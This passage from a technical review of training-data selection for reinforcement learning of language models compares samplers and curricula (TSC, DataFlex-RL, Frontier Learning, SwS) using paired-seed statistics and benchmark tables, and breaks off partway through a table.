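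The third task was financial research, in which a 30-billion-parameter model searches company filings and writes reports that judge models grade against a list of criteria. Partial credit removes most zero-variance groups, but it also makes questions look alike. Four of the five bins had an average spread between 0.11 and 0.13, so TSC had little basis for choosing between bins.

Koyluoglu therefore added a weight that favours the middle bin. If all five beliefs were equal, that weight alone would cause half of the questions to be drawn from that bin, so this version of TSC relies heavily on a simple preference for medium difficulty. It scored 62.8% after 1,280 rollouts, while uniform sampling scored 63.2% after 2,816. Further training did not improve TSC's score, so the reduction in rollouts depends on stopping at the right checkpoint. With one run per method and 100 test questions, the 95%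 interval for the difference between those scores ranges from TSC being 3.7 points behind to 2.6 points ahead.

### Fewer wasted groups, but not a bigger gain

In the table of ten shapes, the share of zero-variance groups that TSC removed had a correlation of about zero with its gain in accuracy. This doesn't support the usual argument for samplers like TSC, which is that fewer such groups mean more learning. For example, TSC removed 57% of these groups at 32 × 4 and gained 2.07 points, but it lost 1.36 points at 4 × 4 after removing a similar share (55%). With only ten shapes, the 95% interval on the correlation runs from −0.63 to +0.63, so a moderate link remains possible.

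Results on the 4-billion-parameter model support the same conclusion. With 64 questions per step, TSC cut the share of zero-variance groups from 54% to 14%, but it and uniform sampling both scored 57.6%. TSC had reached the same score with eight questions per step and an eighth of the rollouts. A large uniform batch probably already contains enough mixed groups that extra ones add little. Learning-rate tuning may also help explain the tie, since it can compensate for a gradient diluted by zero-variance groups.

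The gain did track the variety of difficulty within a step, which Koyluoglu measured as the entropy of the bins that TSC drew from. Entropy is 0 bits if every question in a step comes from one bin, 1 bit if the questions are split evenly between two bins, and 2 bits if they are split evenly between four. Across the ten shapes, the gain rose by about 5.1 points per bit, with a correlation of 0.88. TSC was ahead in every shape above 1.14 bits and behind in every shape below. That threshold was derived from the same ten results, but it also correctly predicted that TSC would be ahead in three further comparisons on Qwen3-0.6B, where it gained between 0.9 and 2.9 points.

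Koyluoglu then tested whether variety causes the gain by changing the variety directly. One experiment varied how random the draws were. At 8 × 8, entropy ranged from 0.55 to 2.05 bits, and the gains showed no pattern (1.35, 2.01, 0.47 and 1.29 points, in order of increasing randomness). The other experiment used the 4 × 4 shape, where TSC trailed uniform sampling the most, and spread each step's four questions over the bins in proportion to each bin's chance of selection. Entropy rose from 0.97 to 1.37 bits. Accuracy rose by 0.89 points, less than half of what the fitted line predicts, and TSC still trailed uniform sampling. Variety can help predict whether TSC will improve accuracy in a given shape, but most of its relationship with the gain must come from some other difference between shapes.

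### More reliable on problems already within reach

An average score can rise because the model solves new problems or because it solves familiar ones more often. Koyluoglu measured these effects separately, using 16 attempts per problem. *Coverage* is the share of problems solved at least once, and *reliability* is the share solved all 16 times. If a problem's pass rate rises from 0.85 to 0.95, its chance of 16 straight successes rises from 7% to 44%, while its chance of at least one success stays near 100%. If the pass rate rises from 0 to 0.05, the chance of 16 straight successes stays near zero, while the chance of at least one rises from 0 to 56%.

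Averaged over the ten shapes, reliability was 12.8% before training, 14.2% after uniform sampling and 15.1% after TSC. Coverage was 73.4%, 75.5% and 75.0%, in the same order. A TSC run made 21 problems newly reliable and a uniform run made 16, but the untrained model already solved most of these 12 to 15 times in 16. After training with either method, the model solved about 36 problems that it had never solved before. But two seeds of the same setting differed by about 32 such problems, so most of those changes are due to chance.

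Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward seems to do this in general. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with their starting models and split each change in accuracy into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right once finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries. Net of problems lost in the same way, the last part added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and maths problems. Where the starting model already finished nearly all its answers, the main gain came from being right more often. TSC's runs limited answers to 4,096 tokens, and Koyluoglu did not measure the effect of finishing separately, so some of the gain in reliability may come from answers that now finish within the limit.

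TSC rarely draws never-solved questions, so it could hardly have expanded coverage. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims for coverage directly. Its method makes eight attempts at each question in the batch, then hands out the remaining rollouts one at a time, each to the question where it adds most to the chance of another success. If every pass rate is assumed equally likely at the start, a question solved eight times in eight has an estimated 90% chance of success on the next attempt. A second extra attempt adds only eight points to the chance of at least one more success, and a third adds one. A question failed eight times gains ten points from the first extra attempt, then eight, then seven, so it keeps receiving attempts after the easy question has stopped. With the same total number of rollouts as GRPO, the method kept single-attempt accuracy about the same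 and raised the chance of solving an AIME 2025 problem at least once in 1,024 attempts by up to 13.3 points.

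## A 591-run comparison with uniform sampling: DataFlex-RL

Most of the gains described so far come from researchers testing their own method, with their own recipe and rarely more than three seeds. In September 2026, Liang and colleagues compared eleven ways of choosing or weighting training data using one shared GRPO recipe, on a platform they call DataFlex-RL. They trained 591 models in all. The main experiment used 156 of these, training Qwen2.5-7B under 13 configurations (the eleven methods and two controls) with the same 12 random seeds for each.

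Every run used the same 15,000 questions, a third each from maths, logic and science. The logic questions are Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. The policy made five attempts at each question it drew, and training lasted 300 steps. Each finished model then answered 12 benchmarks (five in maths, four in logic, three in science) with no randomness. The overall score averages the benchmarks within each subject, then averages the three subjects, so the subjects count equally.

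### Three places to intervene

Let ℓ_i be the GRPO loss of rollout i, averaged over its tokens, and B the number of rollouts in the batch. Plain GRPO minimises the average of ℓ_i. Selection drops some rollouts after the verifier has scored them:

loss = (1/B) Σ m_i ℓ_i, where m_i is 0 or 1

One of the four selection methods, a difficulty filter, keeps a question's rollouts only if their pass rate is strictly between 0.2 and 0.8, which means two or three passes out of five rollouts. The others keep the half of each group whose rewards vary most, the three rollouts in each group with the highest reward per token, or the half of the batch with the largest advantages.

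Reweighting keeps every rollout but changes how much each one counts:

loss = (1/B) Σ w_i ℓ_i, where the weights average 1

Two of the four reweighting methods also use the size of the advantage, so the experiment compares two uses of one signal. If one attempt in five is correct, GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of +1.79 and each failure −0.45. One method weights rollouts by the square root of the advantage's size, so the success counts twice as much as a failure. The other uses an exponential, so the success counts 3.8 times as much. Of the remaining two methods, one reduces the weight of tokens to which the policy assigned low probability, and the other doubles the weight of rollouts with mid-range rewards.

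Mixture adaptation changes which subjects the next questions come from:

loss = Σ_d p_t(d) × E_d[ℓ]

Here p_t(d) is the share of questions from subject d at step t, and E_d is the average over rollouts for that subject. The control holds every share at one third. One of the three adaptive versions favours the subjects with the lowest recent rewards. Another, the teacher-student curriculum, favours subjects whose average reward is changing fastest in either direction, since a rise suggests learning and a fall suggests forgetting.

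The third version comes from Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *DUMP*, who treat each source of questions as an arm of a slot machine. Each source gets a score,

u_d = ā_d + √(2 ln(n + 1) / (n_d + 1))

where ā_d is the average size of recent advantages, n_d is the number of questions drawn from the source and n is the total. The second term brings back sources that the trainer has neglected. The shares are then proportional to exp(u_d / T), and the temperature T decides how sharply the sampler favours the leader. Take three sources that score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. At T = 0.1, the default in DUMP, they get 84%, 11% and 4% of the questions. At T = 1, which Liang and colleagues used, they get 39%, 32% and 29%. DataFlex-RL therefore tests a much gentler version of DUMP than the original.

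### A paired interval

Two runs of one recipe end at different scores, because the seed affects which questions come up and which answers the policy happens to generate. A paired comparison trains the method and the control with the same seed and subtracts one score from the other, which removes whatever luck the two runs share. With n seeds, the 95% interval for the average difference d̄ is

d̄ ± t × s_d / √n

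where s_d is the standard deviation of the n differences and t is 4.30 for three seeds or 2.20 for twelve. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference at all.

In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a modified GRPO objective beat plain GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on three paired seeds. The average difference is 2.2 points and s_d is 0.17, so the interval runs from 1.8 to 2.6. The two methods' scores varied across seeds by 0.46 and 0.60 points, so an unpaired calculation gives an interval about three times as wide.

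### Eleven intervals that include zero

Uniform GRPO raised the overall score from 42.0 to 49.8, a gain of 7.76 points, so the recipe works and the model had room to learn. With 12 seeds, the other methods showed no detectable improvement over uniform sampling.

| Method | Difference from control (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Selection: difficulty filter | +0.08 | −0.67 to 0.82 |
| Selection: most varied half of each group | −0.58 | −1.39 to 0.23 |
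| Selection: highest reward per token | −0.90 | −1.87 to 0.08 |
| Selection: largest advantages | −0.38 | −1.14 to 0.38 |
| Reweighting: improbable tokens turned down | −0.28 | −1.15 to 0.60 |
| Reweighting: square root of advantage | −0.86 | −3.28 to 1.57 |
| Reweighting: exponential of advantage | −0.23 | −1.44 to 0.98 |
| Reweighting: middling rewards doubled | −0.02 | −0.61 to 0.57 |
| Mixture: lagging subjects | +0.45 | −0.09 to 1.00 |
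| Mixture: DUMP | +0.61 | −0.02 to 1.25 |
| Mixture: teacher-student | +0.16 | −0.61 to 0.93 |

Seven of the eight selection and reweighting methods scored below uniform sampling. For all but one of the eight, the interval's upper end is below one point, so a large undetected gain is unlikely under this recipe. Dropping or weighting rollouts by the size of their advantage also made no clear difference.

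The three adaptive mixtures have better estimates, all positive, and DUMP's only just misses significance. Liang and colleagues ran them as a separate campaign with its own control, which scored 49.0. The main control scored 49.8, although both are supposed to draw equally from the three subjects. That 0.77-point gap is larger than any adaptive mixture's lead, and all three mixtures scored below the main control. Pairing within a campaign is the right procedure, but a lead of 0.61 points is hard to trust when two supposedly equivalent controls differ by more.

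On Llama-3.1-8B, again with 12 seeds, uniform GRPO gained 10.25 points. The gain was 1.09 points smaller with the difficulty filter, 0.71 smaller when selecting the most varied half, and 0.26 smaller when selecting the largest advantages. All three intervals include zero. Liang and colleagues give only unpaired averages for the other methods, which range from 18.7 for exponential weighting to 22.0 for doubling middling rewards, compared with 21.1 for uniform sampling. On Qwen, exponential weighting was only 0.2 points behind uniform sampling.

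DataFlex-RL also tests some of the methods at other model sizes with three seeds. The difficulty filter trailed uniform sampling by 0.8 points on the 1.5B and 3B Qwen models and led by 1.2 points on the 14B model. The filter may help larger models, but three seeds are too few to tell.

### How a false winner appears

With only the first three seeds on Qwen2.5-7B, keeping the largest advantages was the best of the four selection methods. With all 12 seeds, it fell below uniform sampling and the difficulty filter took the lead. Chance alone can produce such a change. One selection method's scores had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points across seeds, so a three-seed average has a standard error of about 0.7. If four methods are equally good, the one that scores highest will on average finish about 0.7 points above their true score, and many published gains are of that size.

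*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant that redistributes credit among correct solutions, and one of its tables shows how much the result depends on the seed. On seed 42, which the main experiment uses, the variant solved 8.6% of AIME problems on a single attempt and GRPO solved 7.6%, but on the other two seeds the variant was behind by 0.1 and 0.5 points. The variant's gain in problems solved at least once in 256 attempts is much more credible, because it led by 4.4 points on the main seed and by 3.4 and 2.3 on the others. Differences between seeds can also be far larger. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), two seeds of one fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model scored 76.2 and 68.7, a wider gap than any change to the data or recipe produced in the study.

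The choice of benchmarks can also decide which method looks best. Liang and colleagues tested nine configurations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version already tuned to follow instructions. On five maths benchmarks and one science benchmark, the top two methods were keeping the largest advantages and doubling middling rewards. On all 12 benchmarks, the top two were the highest reward per token and the difficulty filter. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33. For example, doubling middling rewards had the highest average in logic and the lowest in science, so leaving out logic would hide its best result relative to the other methods.

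"Reversal" slightly overstates this result. With nine methods, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 in either direction before chance is an unlikely explanation, and these averages come from only three seeds. The six-benchmark test also separated the best method from the worst by only 0.9 points, which is within the noise. Its ranking therefore gives almost no information about the full one. Dropping any single benchmark from the twelve changed the ranking much less, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.98.

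Grading mistakes can do more damage than either. Liang and colleagues had to throw out an earlier set of Llama scores because their evaluator had silently given zero to maths tasks it didn't support. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-tested several versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, each trained further with reinforcement learning. One project had reported gains of 10–15% on three maths benchmarks, but the re-test found no significant gain for it. Only one of the versions improved robustly.

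### What the test leaves open

The selection results are weaker evidence against difficulty filtering than they look, because the loss sum is still divided by B after rollouts are dropped and the filter, unlike DAPO's, doesn't refill the batch. Dropping a zero-variance group therefore changes only the small KL penalty.

The DataFlex-RL filter also drops groups with one or four passes, which do carry a signal. A question that the policy solves exactly half the time produces such a group 31% of the time. The filter can only remove reward signal from an update, so a difference of +0.08 points is a fairly good result and suggests that the discarded groups mattered little. A control on the instruction-tuned model supports this. A filter that dropped the same number of groups at random scored 54.3, against 53.8 for the difficulty filter.

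Five rollouts also give only a coarse pass rate, with six possible values. The selection and reweighting methods save no rollouts because they act after generation. The experiment compares accuracy at the end of 300 steps, so a method that only speeds up learning could look useless. DARE's sampler nearly did when its final accuracy barely beat that of random selection.

Every method also ran with one learning rate and one set of hyperparameters. This is a fair test of adding a data policy to an existing recipe, but it is less fair to methods that change the size of the update, as Koyluoglu's experiments showed for prioritised sampling.

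Other signals may work better than the ones on the platform. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) scores each answer by summing the policy's uncertainty over the answer's most uncertain 0.5% of tokens. The method generates extra rollouts and trains on half of them, choosing the highest-scoring correct answers and random wrong ones. The paper reports that this beat training on every rollout. Most other gains reported on the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model failed to replicate, so the test needs repeating on other models.

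### Is there a conflict with the Thompson-sampled curriculum?

Koyluoglu found an average gain of 0.64 points for the Thompson-sampled curriculum, which corresponds to an interval of about 0.1 to 1.1. This gain falls inside the DataFlex-RL intervals for the difficulty filter, two of the reweighting methods and all three mixtures. Liang and colleagues had 12 paired seeds, but with the spread they observed for the difficulty filter, an experiment would need about 28 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of that size.

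Gains in the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Koyluoglu averaged several random attempts at held-out problems from the training pool, while DataFlex-RL scores one fixed answer per question on outside benchmarks in three subjects. The curriculum's gain on MATH-500 was about half its gain on the held-out problems. If the gain on DataFlex-RL's average were also halved, it would be about 0.3 points, and detecting it would take roughly a hundred seeds.

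The methods also differ, because no method in DataFlex-RL picks individual questions by difficulty before generation. Mixture adaptation acts before generation, but it can only choose between maths, logic and science.

The two sets of results are compatible. A carefully tuned sampler can probably add a fraction of a point to final accuracy on a fixed pool, and it can save rollouts. They differ on how much to expect from such methods in general, and on that question the 12-seed evidence deserves more weight than the many papers that report gains of one or two points from a few runs.

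### Frontier Learning: making new questions instead of choosing old ones

*Frontier Learning*, also from September 2026, reports far larger gains. Faro, Ramesh and colleagues train models on problems that a program generates, such as computing the exact probability of a dice outcome. The program's settings, here the number of dice and the number of faces on each, define a *level*, and the program can generate unlimited new problems at each level.

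The sampler tracks a quantity called regret. If the policy solves a problem in s of n attempts, the regret is

ρ = 1 − s/n if s is at least 1, and 0 if s is 0

With eight attempts, one success gives 0.875, four give 0.5 and seven give 0.125. So unlike LILO's score, regret strongly prefers the harder problem, and unlike the Kimi rule, it gives no weight to problems that the policy never solves. Each training step works like this:

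1. The sampler draws four levels from a store of up to 100. It favours levels with high average regret and adds a bonus for levels it hasn't drawn recently.
2. It replaces each level, with a probability of 30%, by a random new one.
3. It may alter one setting of a remaining level, for example by adding a die. The chance of this *mutation* is 40% if the policy solves between 5% and 95% of the level's attempts, 25% if it solves more and 2% if it solves fewer.
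4. The program writes 16 problems for each level, the policy attempts each problem eight times, and GRPO updates the policy.
5. The sampler recalculates the regret of those levels. New levels join the store, and once it is full they push out the lowest-priority ones.

Faro, Ramesh and colleagues averaged results over four seeds. The uniform baseline draws from eight levels that stay fixed throughout the run. The best baseline is whichever of four to six other methods scored highest on the task.

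| Task | Model | Uniform | Best baseline | Frontier Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Qwen3-4B-Base | 44.2% | 44.7% | 50.9% |
| Countdown | Llama-3.2-3B | 25.3% | 33.8% | 39.2% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | Qwen3-4B | 39.5% | 41.1% | 45.2% |
| Decimal arithmetic | Qwen3-4B-Base | 28.0% | 31.0% | 34.7% |
| Dice, 500 steps | Qwen3-4B-Base | 31.9% | 33.3% | 71.8% |
| Largest island in a grid, 500 steps | Olmo3-7B | 45.3% | 52.0% | 73.7% |

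With four seeds and spreads of two to four points, the leads on Sokoban and decimal arithmetic could be due to chance. The dice and island gains are far larger. On four-dice problems, Frontier Learning reached 72.6%, while the standard baselines stayed below 5.5%.

Poor tuning of the baselines probably doesn't explain the dice result, because better tuning would have to add nearly 40 points. The researchers tried six learning rates for two of the baselines on that task, and neither got above about 35%, though they used only one seed and didn't repeat the check for the other tasks or baselines. Extra compute doesn't explain the result either. Frontier Learning took 27.8 hours, against 18.7 for the fastest baseline, but it had already reached 68.0% after 18.7 hours.

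The component tests largely reconcile these gains with the DataFlex-RL result. A baseline that applied the same regret signal to the eight fixed levels scored 31.2% on the dice task, slightly below uniform sampling. Adding random new levels raised the score only to 33.5%, while adding mutation instead raised it to 62.5%. So with a fixed pool, targeting gained nothing here either, and the improvement came from creating harder variants of levels that the policy could partly solve. Targeting did seem to matter once the pool could grow, since uniform sampling with a flat mutation rate reached only 47.1%, though those runs varied by more than ten points.

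Generated tasks suit this approach for several reasons. Difficulty is measured per level rather than per question, so each visit gives 128 attempts to judge it by, compared with five per question in DataFlex-RL. *Wiki-R1* (2026), which covers questions about images that need outside knowledge, had sparser measurements. Curriculum sampling alone made its results worse, and helped only once the method shared each difficulty measurement with related questions. Neighbouring levels of a generated task also need nearly the same skill, so learning to handle three dice helps with four. A pool of maths competition problems has no such sequence of levels and may not contain a useful next question.

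DUMP's results fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues trained on 15 sources of logic questions, five of which were Knights and Knaves puzzles with three to seven characters. Each source's score is an average reward between −2 and 2. The paper reports that the overall average rose from 0.90 to 1.17, but its listed scores with DUMP average 1.02, a gain of about 0.12. Nearly all of the gain comes from the five puzzle sources, which improved by 0.32 on average, while the other ten improved by 0.02. A curriculum for visual Sudoku has a similar advantage. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) reports that it beat a rival adaptive curriculum by 17.6 points on one group of puzzles, where its three seeds differed by only 1.2 points.

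Generated tasks also make it easier to do well on the test. Faro, Ramesh and colleagues tested on levels that the training runs never used, but the same programs generated both sets, so any new level the policy masters is close to something on the test. DataFlex-RL trained on Knights and Knaves and also tested on three other kinds of logic problem. No one has yet shown that learning to handle five dice this way makes a model better at the probability questions in a maths exam.

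## Finding weaknesses in training logs and writing new maths problems: SwS

Frontier Learning can make a dice problem harder by adding a die. Ordinary maths problems have no such difficulty setting, so a trainer who wants more problems like the ones the policy fails has to work out what the failures have in common and write new problems that share it. *SwS* (Self-aware Weakness-driven problem Synthesis) uses language models for both steps. Liang, Li and colleagues released it in June 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS later that year.

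SwS trains a policy once and picks out the problems the policy failed to learn. A language model then writes a million new problems around the same concepts, and the policy trains again on the original problems plus 40,000 of the new ones. The paper compares the result with a policy that kept training on only the original problems. Averaged over eight maths benchmarks, SwS scored 10.0 points higher at 7 billion parameters, 7.7 points higher at 32 billion and 2.5 points higher at 3 billion. The gains at 7 and 32 billion far exceed any that DataFlex-RL reported from choosing or reweighting existing questions, but they depend heavily on a few small benchmarks.

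### A first training run to find the failures

The first stage is 200 steps of GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. Qwen2.5-7B trained on 12,000 MATH problems, and the 32-billion-parameter model trained on 17,545 problems from two public competition sets.

Liang and colleagues tried testing the base model before reinforcement learning and treating its failures as weaknesses, which takes less compute than finding them during training. However, the model quickly learned many of the failed problems once reinforcement learning began. A base model is also sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so some of its failures have little to do with maths. Liang and colleagues then tried a model fine-tuned for one epoch on human-written solutions, and it failed more of the problems than the base model did.

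During the first stage, SwS records each problem's pass rate in every epoch, written a_1 to a_T. It flags a problem as a weakness if

max(a_1, …, a_T) < 0.5 and slope(a_1, …, a_T) < 0

where the slope is that of a straight line fitted to the pass rates. Suppose the pass rates over four epochs are 0.25, 0.375, 0.125 and 0. The maximum is 0.375. The epochs lie −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 from their midpoint, so the slope is

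(−1.5 × 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.375 + 0.5 × 0.125 + 1.5 × 0) / 5 = −0.1

and SwS flags the problem. With the same four numbers in reverse order the slope is +0.1, and SwS leaves the problem alone because the policy seems to be learning it.

Testing a problem's maximum pass rate is strict when there are many epochs, because one visit at 50% or above is enough to escape the flag. If the stated batch size of 1,024 counts problems, the policy visited each MATH problem about 17 times. The policy solves a problem with a steady pass rate of 0.25 on at least four of eight attempts in 11% of visits, so the problem has an 87% chance of escaping the flag over 17 visits. At a steady pass rate of 0.1, the chance is only 8%. In practice, the rule flags problems that the policy solves about one time in ten or less.

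The slope is a less reliable test. If a problem's true pass rate stays at 0.1 throughout the run, the fitted line tilts up or down by chance, so the rule misses roughly half of the problems on which the policy is stuck. It also misses the problems that the policy always fails, because their slope is exactly zero. This is surely unintended, since Liang and colleagues describe weaknesses as problems that the model "consistently fails to learn". The appendix doesn't mention this case. In its comparison of the base, fine-tuned and reinforcement-learned models, a problem counts as failed when none of eight answers is correct, which covers exactly the problems that the printed rule leaves out. Requiring a slope of zero or less would include them.

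The rule flagged 915 of the 12,000 MATH problems for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 1,905 of 17,545 for the larger one.

### From failed problems to a million drafts

SwS next sorts the flagged problems into the seven subjects of the MATH dataset, such as geometry and number theory. The competition sets have no subject labels, so the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct assigns them.

A language model then lists the concepts behind each failure. In one failed geometry problem, points P and Q lie on opposite sides of a triangle's plane, and each is equally far from the triangle's three corners. The model's list for this problem includes the properties of equilateral triangles and the distance formula in three dimensions.

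To write a new problem, SwS draws a handful of concepts from one subject. It picks the first in proportion to how often it appears. Each later concept c gets a score,

Score(c) = Co(c) + Sim(c)

and SwS draws the next concept with probability proportional to exp(Score(c) / τ), where τ is a temperature. Co(c) counts how often c has appeared in the same list as the concepts already drawn, and Sim(c) measures how close its meaning is to theirs, on a scale that stops at 1. Suppose one candidate has appeared alongside the chosen concepts four times and has a similarity of 0.6, while another has appeared once and has a similarity of 0.7. The scores are 4.6 and 1.7, and at a temperature of 1 the first is 18 times as likely to be drawn. The counts have no upper limit in the printed formula, so they can easily outweigh similarity. This should keep the combinations coherent, and it should also keep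 them conventional.

The budget for each subject depends on its failure rate. If f_i is the share of subject i's training problems that SwS flagged, and B is the total number of problems to write, the subject gets

B_i = B × f_i / (f_1 + f_2 + …)

If three subjects had hypothetical failure rates of 12% for intermediate algebra, 8% for geometry and 4% for prealgebra, a budget of one million new problems would give them 500,000, 333,000 and 167,000 respectively. The formula uses failure rates, so the number of problems already in each subject doesn't affect the split. If the pool held 1,000 intermediate algebra problems and 3,000 prealgebra problems, each subject would have 120 failures, but intermediate algebra would still get three times as many new problems.

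Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct writes the drafts. The prompt gives it the concepts and the subject, always specifies competition level so that the problems aren't too easy, and rules out proofs, multiple choice and questions in several parts. The paper's examples show that a draft can be only loosely related to the problem the policy originally failed. In one draft derived from the problem about P and Q, two tangents from a point to a circle of radius r meet at 60° and have length r√3, and the task is to find the distance from the point to the centre. The answer is 2r, and the policy found it half the time. The draft shares the idea of distance with the original but needs no three-dimensional reasoning, so SwS covers a broad area around a failure and may miss the step where the policy failed.

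### Four filters

Most drafts never reach training. In the 32-billion-parameter run they passed through these filters:

1. SwS removes any multiple-choice, multi-part or proof questions that slipped through.
2. A language model rates each draft for format, factual accuracy, difficulty, use of the given concepts and solvability. A single "bad" rating is enough to drop it. This is the strictest filter and removes 78% of the drafts that reach it.
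3. A strong reasoning model, QwQ-32B, answers each problem several times. The most frequent answer becomes the answer key, and SwS drops the problem if fewer than half of the attempts agree on it.
4. The policy from the first stage attempts each problem eight times. SwS keeps the problem if two to six attempts match the key, a pass rate of 25% to 75%.

The rejected drafts are often clumsy. One is a question about both the third angle and the area of a triangle with angles of 60° and 90° and sides AB = 4 and BC = 7. Liang and colleagues list it as a multi-part question. The triangle is also impossible, because those angles make BC equal to 4√3, about 6.93.

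The last filter selects problems of medium difficulty, as DARE and the staged GSM8K curriculum do, and also screens out wrong answer keys. When a key is wrong, correct solutions never match it and incorrect ones usually don't either, so the measured pass rate is close to zero and the filter rejects the problem. The pass rate doesn't distinguish a mislabelled easy problem from a correctly labelled one that is too hard, but the filter rejects both.

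Liang and colleagues tested how well this works with a deliberately modest answer-writer, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on MATH-500, where the true answers are known.

| Which answers count as keys | Problems left | Correct keys |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt | 500 | 80.6% |
| The most frequent answer | 500 | 85.4% |
| The same, if more than half of the attempts agree | 444 | 94.4% |
| The same, if the policy also gives that answer at least 25% of the time | 407 | 97.5% |

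The agreement rule cuts the number of wrong keys from about 73 to 25. Checking the keys against the policy's own attempts lowers it to about 10, but also removes roughly 22 problems whose keys were right. This test somewhat overstates how well the filters work, because every MATH-500 problem has a correct answer, while some of the synthetic drafts have none. Two models from the same family may also make the same mistake, and a wrong key passes the policy check if the policy reproduces it twice in eight attempts.

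The paper's illustration includes draft problems without a valid answer. One, labelled unsolvable, makes D the midpoint of a side and then states that one half of the side is three units longer than the other. The policy never matched its answer key. Another, given as an example of a hard problem, asks for the radius of a triangle's inscribed circle and states that a line through the circle's centre is tangent to it, which is impossible. The policy still matched the answer key of 2 on one attempt in sixteen. The 25% threshold would reject both problems, but a threshold that accepted any success could let the second one in.

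### What the second round of training gained

In the second stage, the policy from the first stage trains for another 600 steps on the original problems mixed with 40,000 synthetic ones. The trainer updates only on problems with a current pass rate between 10% and 90%. With eight rollouts per problem, this discards the problems whose rollouts all pass or all fail. The results for the 32-billion-parameter model are below, where "Continued" is the policy that kept training on the original problems.

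| Benchmark | Questions | Continued | SwS | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.1% | 96.3% | +0.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 54.7% | 60.5% | +5.8 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 85.6% | 89.4% | +3.8 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 385 | 73.8% | 80.3% | +6.5 |
| Minerva | 272 | 43.4% | 47.1% | +3.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 85.0% | 90.0% | +5.0 |
| AIME 2024, one pass | 30 | 40.0% | 43.3% | +3.3 |
| AIME 2025, one pass | 30 | 6.7% | 40.0% | +33.3 |
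| AIME 2024, average of 32 passes | 30 | 30.7% | 33.0% | +2.3 |
| AIME 2025, average of 32 passes | 30 | 24.6% | 31.8% | +7.2 |

The headline gain of 7.7 points is an average over the first eight rows, which include the one-pass AIME scores. On the AIME 2025 pass, the continued policy solved two of 30 problems, although it solves about seven on average. That unlucky pass accounts for more than half of the headline gain. With the 32-pass scores instead, **the average gain falls to 4.3 points**. The gain on the five benchmarks with more than 100 questions is similar, at 4.0 points.

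The smaller model's average gain also depends partly on a few problems in small tests. Qwen2.5-7B gained 10.0 points on average, with gains of 16.7 on AIME 2024 (five problems) and 13.3 on AIME 2025 (four problems). Those nine problems contribute 3.75 of the 10 points. AMC and the two AIME tests make up three eighths of the average but have only 100 questions between them, against 3,151 in the other five tests. A version of SwS built on a maths-specialised 7-billion-parameter model gained 6.4 points on average, with a gain of 12.5 on AMC (five questions).

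The SwS table gives one score per configuration and no spread across seeds. DataFlex-RL measured a spread of about 1.2 points between seeds for one selection method, although on different benchmarks, and a gain of about four points is larger than that. The synthetic problems very probably helped the 32-billion-parameter model, but by about half the headline gain.

Liang and colleagues also tested the policies on the MATH training problems that Qwen2.5-7B had persistently failed. The policy trained on the augmented set solved more of them than the one that continued on the original set, even though each original problem came up about a quarter as often in its training. The gains were largest in the weakest subjects, at 20% in intermediate algebra and 5% each in geometry and precalculus. Outside intermediate algebra, the gains are small in absolute terms. The 915 failures average about 130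 per subject, so 5% is six or seven problems.

A policy may fail a problem eight times in a row by bad luck, so it is easy to overcount the failures that training fixes. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, measured this effect on about 1,250 maths problems that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had failed on all eight attempts. Given eight new attempts at each problem, the same untrained model solved 9.5% of them at least once. After training on synthetic problems derived from these failures, it solved 25.0%. A simple before-and-after count would have credited training with all of these recoveries, although new attempts without training recovered more than a third as many. SwS compares two trained policies on the same failed problems, so this kind of luck helps both equally.

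### Targeting, or just more problems?

The comparison with continued training doesn't show that targeting weaknesses helped. The continued policy kept training on the same 12,000 or 17,545 problems, while the SwS policy had 40,000 new ones, and any 40,000 reasonable problems might have worked as well.

Liang and colleagues ran one experiment that separates the two explanations. They drew 40,000 existing problems from Big-Math, a large public collection, instead of writing new ones. For the targeted set, they embedded every problem, measured its distance to the nearest of the 915 failures in each subject, and took the closest ones, with the subject budgets set by failure rate as before. For the control set, they drew the same number of Big-Math problems at random. They then trained one policy on each set, together with the original problems.

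The policy trained on targeted problems outperformed the one trained on random problems, both on the eight benchmarks combined and on the competition tests alone. The paper shows this in accuracy curves without a table of scores, so we don't know how much of the 10-point gain comes from targeting. A third curve shows that the random set did worse because the policy soon solved most of its problems on every attempt, and they stopped producing any training signal, while the problems that resembled the policy's failures stayed hard enough to learn from.

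The targeted set differs from the control in difficulty as well as subject matter, because problems that resemble failures are harder than random ones. The earlier sections give plenty of reason to think that medium difficulty alone speeds up learning. A cleaner control would use random problems with the same pass rates as the targeted ones, but SwS doesn't include one.

In *Beyond Pass@1* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up led by the same first author, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct writes variants of the problems it struggles with during training. When the model solves a problem one to four times in eight attempts, it uses each correct solution to write eight new problems that should have the same answer as the original. The variants need no new labels because the original answer is reused. The trainer rewards the model for writing a variant only if the model then solves it one to five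 times in eight.

The ablation compares this method with three alternatives: training for longer on the original problems, making more attempts at the problems the policy struggles with, and writing variants of easier problems, which the policy solves three to six times out of eight. The first column of scores averages six competition-style tests, each run 32 times. The second, calculated here from the same table, is the average without AIME 2024 and 2025.

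| Training | Six tests | Without AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | 22.5% | 19.1% |
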